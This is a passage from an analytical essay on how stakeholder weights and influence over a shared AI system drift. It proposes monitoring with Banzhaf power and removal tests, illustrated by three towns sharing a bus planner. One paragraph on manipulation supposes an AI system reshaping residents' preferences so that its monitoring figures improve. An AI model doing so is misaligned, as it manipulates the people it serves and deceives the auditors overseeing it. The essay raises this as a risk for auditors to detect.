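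The experiment is an illustration, not evidence about real moral change. Freedman chose the centuries' values by hand and notes that the winners in uniform juries "largely follow by construction". She also fixed the bases in advance instead of learning them, and a language model wrote and rated all the responses. She did not test the sliding window or the error bound.

### Changes in size and changes in entitlement

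If developers recruit jurors at random, the jury also tracks changes in the size of groups, but with a lag. If a group's share of the population rises by one point each period, from 21 to 25 per cent, a five-period jury gives it 23 per cent of the seats on average, two points below its current share. This design assumes that everyone should have an equal chance of selection, so it doesn't account for claims based on a stakeholder's contributions or on what it could do alone.

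Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025), in *Negotiative Alignment*, propose changing the weights. They asked 35 Montreal residents about public spaces. A small prototype then combined six groups' ratings of how inclusive one street was. Each group started with a sixth of the weight. After one round, the group whose rating was furthest from the average had a third, and about a fifth of the total weight had moved between groups.

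This rule keeps minority views from being averaged away, but it bases a group's weight on how much it disagrees with the others instead of what it is entitled to. A group could therefore gain weight by exaggerating its disagreement. Mushkani and colleagues also propose a measure of how much the weights change between rounds. It falls to zero when the weights stop changing, whether or not the stakeholders would accept them as fair.

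### A monitoring procedure

The measures in earlier sections could be used to compare stakeholders' shares with any chosen benchmark. The following procedure is one possible way to apply them, but it is not an established method.

1. Record the stated weights, the decision rule, the version of the model and the list of stakeholders.
2. Estimate each stakeholder's effective influence, using the Banzhaf index for votes and the removal test for weighted sums or pooled training. Rescale removal scores to add up to 100 per cent.
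3. Choose a yardstick and calculate each stakeholder's share from data for the same date.
4. On fixed dates, calculate the gap between stated weights and yardstick shares, and the gap between effective influence and yardstick shares. Each total is half the sum of the absolute differences, as in MAL. Report each stakeholder's own gap as well.
5. Attribute each change to the yardstick, the weights or the decision rule, and list changes in membership separately.

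The interval between measurements can affect the result. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) describes systems that serve different stakeholders at different times, and distinguishes evaluation at the end, at regular intervals and at every step. If three stakeholders take turns deciding for a year each, an annual measurement will show one of them with all the influence, while a three-year measurement will show equal shares.

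Removal tests on a trained model take a lot of resources, so auditors may want a less demanding check between them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, summarise a model's behaviour as its impact on each feature that people care about, compared with choosing at random between two options. Suppose a transport-planning model has an impact of 0.2 on punctuality and −0.1 on affordability. A town that values punctuality at 3 and affordability at 1 gains 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A town with those values reversed gets 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it would do better with random choices.

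This calculation needs no retraining, but it assumes that each stakeholder's utility is a weighted sum of the features. It also measures benefit instead of influence, so it can mistake luck for influence, as the measure of strategic power can. The result can change when users start asking different questions, even if the model and weights stay the same. Auditors should therefore test both the old questions and current ones.

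### Three towns and one vote

Suppose towns A, B and C share an AI system that plans their buses. A model of each town's preferences votes on every proposed route change. A's model has 50 votes, B's has 30 and C's has 20, and a change needs 51 to pass. The votes match the towns' population shares when they adopt the rule, but those shares later move to 35, 40 and 25 per cent.

| | Votes | Population (%) | Banzhaf power (%) | Weight gap (points) | Power gap (points) |
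|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 0 | 10 |
| After the population shift | 50, 30, 20 | 35, 40, 25 | 60, 20, 20 | 15 | 25 |
| One vote moves from A to B | 49, 31, 20 | 35, 40, 25 | 33, 33, 33 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Votes reset to population | 35, 40, 25 | 35, 40, 25 | 33, 33, 33 | 0 | 8.3 |

After the shift, the weight gap is 15 points (half of 15 + 10 + 5) and the power gap is 25 points (half of 25 + 20 + 5). Moving one vote barely reduces the weight gap, but it cuts the power gap by two thirds, to 8.3 points, because B and C can now pass a proposal without A. A complete reset would not reduce the power gap further, because no combination of votes and threshold for three voters can bring it below 8.3 points with these populations.

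The towns could also equalise their power by keeping the original votes and raising the threshold to 81, but this would give each of them a veto. Only one of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes would then pass a proposal, compared with four after moving one vote from A to B. Auditors should therefore record each town's absolute Banzhaf index as well as its share of the power.

Moving one point of weight alters far fewer decisions in a weighted sum than in the jury. Suppose each town's gain or loss from a route change is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, independently of the others, and the system approves route changes with a positive weighted total. Shifting the weights from 50, 30 and 20 to 49, 31 and 20 then alters about 0.8 per cent of decisions. In the jury, under the coin model, the same shift alters 12.5 per cent.

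A lottery would remove the jumps. Under a random dictatorship, the system picks one stakeholder with a probability equal to its weight and follows that stakeholder's preferences, so weights of 35, 40 and 25 per cent give exactly those chances of deciding. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training has the same expected impact in the limiting case where choices contain no randomness and each annotator has the same share of the judgments on every question. The method suits a long series of small decisions better than a single important one, where a town might reasonably object to a lottery.

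Attribution also needs care when power can jump, because the effect assigned to each change can depend on the order of calculation. Between adoption and the transfer of one vote, the power gap falls from 10 to 8.3 points. In the order that events occurred, the population shift first adds 15 points, then the transfer removes 16.7. If auditors calculate the transfer first, using the old populations, it adds 6.7 points and the population shift then removes 8.3. Averaging the two orders gives +3.3 for population and −5 for the transfer. When the dates are known, the actual order seems more useful than an average that describes neither sequence.

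New members need a separate entry because their arrival alone can change the gap. If a fourth town joins the bus network with 10 per cent of the population and no votes, and the other towns keep their votes and relative sizes, the weight gap rises from 15 to 18.5 points.

### Choosing what the shares should follow

The same votes can look fair or unfair depending on the measure. The following figures for the three towns are invented. The last row assumes that the towns gain 100 together, while A could gain 40 alone and B and C 10 each. Nash's bargaining solution gives each town what it could gain alone plus a third of the remaining 40. It ignores deals between only two towns.

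| Yardstick | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Gap from votes of 50, 30 and 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 35 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Users | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Contributors | 55 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Bargaining power | 53 | 23 | 23 | 7 |

Counting the people affected gives equal standing to everyone whose life the system changes, including those who never use it. It also fits Coyne's condition that annotators with authority be representative. Its main weakness is ignoring how much each person has at stake. In the Montreal study, wheelchair users rated one street 1 out of 4 for accessibility, while some other participants rated it 4. Someone must also decide how small an effect is too small to count.

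Users are easier to identify, and they have direct experience of the system's mistakes. But counting only users excludes people affected by decisions that others make using the system. It can also create a feedback loop. If bad service drives away C's passengers, C's share of users falls, which then justifies giving C even less weight.

Contributors have a claim because the system may depend on their money, data or work, and a say in its objective gives them a reason to keep contributing. The IMF and the World Bank both link votes to financial stakes. But a contribution yardstick lets wealthier stakeholders buy influence over people who cannot afford to contribute. It could also give no weight to the communities a system affects most. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing, where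 these communities have the least access to correcting the model.

The argument for using bargaining power is that it helps keep agreements stable. Stakeholders can usually leave an agreement or stop supporting it, and one that could do better alone may do so if the others ignore its alternatives. If A's separate gain rose to 55, a fixed half of the joint gain would no longer be enough to keep it in the network.

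The objection is that tracking power rewards those who seize it. Suppose A buys the only bus depot, so B and C can gain nothing alone. A's bargaining share rises from 53 to 60 per cent, although the network produces no more than before. Mushkani and colleagues raise the related problem that simple bargaining rules assume everyone bargains on equal terms, which disadvantaged groups do not. They suggest looking for rules that protect these groups' influence.

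The stability argument is sound, but it justifies only a minimum share, not a standard for setting shares. In the earlier two-member example, A has no reason to leave while it receives more than it could gain alone, so the agreement can survive without giving it 53. Monitors could therefore base shares on another standard and check separately that each stakeholder gains more by staying than by leaving. Even a minimum concedes something to a stakeholder that improves its alternatives by force, so monitors could count only lawful alternatives towards the minimum and treat the others as a security risk.

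If stakeholders have agreed in advance how the weights will change, as under Critch and Russell's rule, the agreed path is the yardstick.

### Separating drift from measurement error

Some AI systems have no written weights. A developer may ask a language model to judge how well a plan serves several people, and how much each person counts then depends on the model. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested how stable such judgments are. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and produced 55 versions of each with the same content but different wording, order or formatting.

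In one test, a judge gave each person a weight and a satisfaction score. The weights changed between versions of the same plan, although the group stayed the same. With eight people, a weight typically varied by about 11 per cent of its value, or roughly two percentage points for a weight of 20 per cent. These changes moved a plan's total score by an average of 14 per cent of the standard deviation between versions, and by 38 per cent or more in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

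The effect of changing people's weights depends on how much their satisfaction with the plan differs. If two people's satisfaction scores are 9 and 1, changing their weights from 50 and 50 to 60 and 40 per cent raises the weighted total from 5 to 5.8. If both scores are 5, the change has no effect. Weight changes explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the total variation in scores, but they could still change which of two similar plans won.

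Zheng and colleagues recommend setting the weights before the judge sees any plan. When they replaced the judge's weights with equal ones and kept its satisfaction scores, the variance for groups of eight fell by a quarter. Fixed weights are also easier to monitor because auditors can read them directly. However, they may be inappropriate, and they can still drift from the yardstick as the group changes.

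Removal tests also contain error because training runs differ by chance. If the typical error in a stakeholder's measured influence is two points at each date, the typical error in the change between dates is about 2.8 points, so auditors should not treat a change of less than five or six points as drift. Power estimates for large voting systems can also contain sampling error. *InfluenceNet* (2025), for example, estimated power from 10,000 random coalitions.

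### Manipulation and who should measure

Stakeholders have a reason to influence any figure that determines their weight. A town could raise its share of users by subsidising fares, and a company could do so with fake accounts. They can also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that one annotator can gain influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no annotator actually cares about. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the trained system arbitrarily bad.

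Some decision rules remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying under a random dictatorship, or when people vote separately on each question under a rule where extra support never hurts an option. These rules don't take into account how strongly people claim to feel, so exaggerating has no effect. However, they don't prevent misreporting of the population or user counts behind the weights.

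An AI system can also change the preferences that auditors use to judge it. Klassen and colleagues point out that similar preferences are easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to make people more alike. Suppose the bus planner persuades B's residents to want what A's residents want. The monitoring figures then improve, because removing A's preferences changes few decisions and satisfaction rises in both towns.

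The way auditors measure preferences can also affect the results. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question. In one classic experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when its results were described in terms of survival instead of deaths. Auditors should therefore use the same wording at both dates. They should also compare the system's users with similar people who have not used it. A difference between the two groups would not prove manipulation, since users may have learned something, but it would justify a closer look.

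No single party seems well placed to do all the measuring. The developer has the access and computing power for removal tests, but it has an interest in the results. Stakeholders also have an interest in how their power or population is measured. A statistics agency could supply population figures, an independent auditor with access to the model could estimate influence, and every stakeholder could receive the data it needs to repeat the calculations.

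Freedman's jury makes part of this easier, because anyone with the jurors' rankings can recount the vote. The operator still chooses the jurors, questions and voting rule. Freedman warns that if the operator isn't open about these choices, the results could appear democratically legitimate while being unrepresentative.

### When a gap should prompt a review

Automatic correction works best when the data are public, the stakeholders have agreed on the measure, and small changes in weight have small effects. A weighted sum that follows official population figures could meet all three conditions. Automatic correction also prevents over-represented stakeholders from blocking every change, as they can when a new allocation needs their consent.

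A review is safer than an automatic formula when stakeholders dispute the measure, when someone may have manipulated the data or when a correction would change who can win a vote. Auditors should recalculate every stakeholder's power before changing any weights. In the jury of three towns, moving one vote ends A's dominance, and the towns should decide whether they want that result before a formula makes the change.

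The trigger for a review should be larger than the measurement error, and a gap that lasts for two measurements is better evidence of drift than a single high reading. The trigger should also allow for gaps that no correction can close. The smallest power gap the three towns can achieve is 8.3 points, so a five-point trigger would prompt a review after every measurement. They could instead base the trigger on how far the gap exceeds 8.3 points. A separate trigger for individual stakeholders would show when a small group has lost much of its share without greatly changing the total gap.

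Reviews also need a deadline and a default. At the IMF, shares stay the same when members cannot agree, so over-represented members benefit from delay. The towns could agree that a third of the weight gap will close automatically if a review produces no agreement within a year, which would change the votes from 50, 30 and 20 to 45, 33.3 and 21.7. This would be a moderate correction in a weighted sum, but in the jury it would immediately give all three towns equal power. The towns would need a different default there, such as a temporary lottery with weights that move gradually towards the yardstick.
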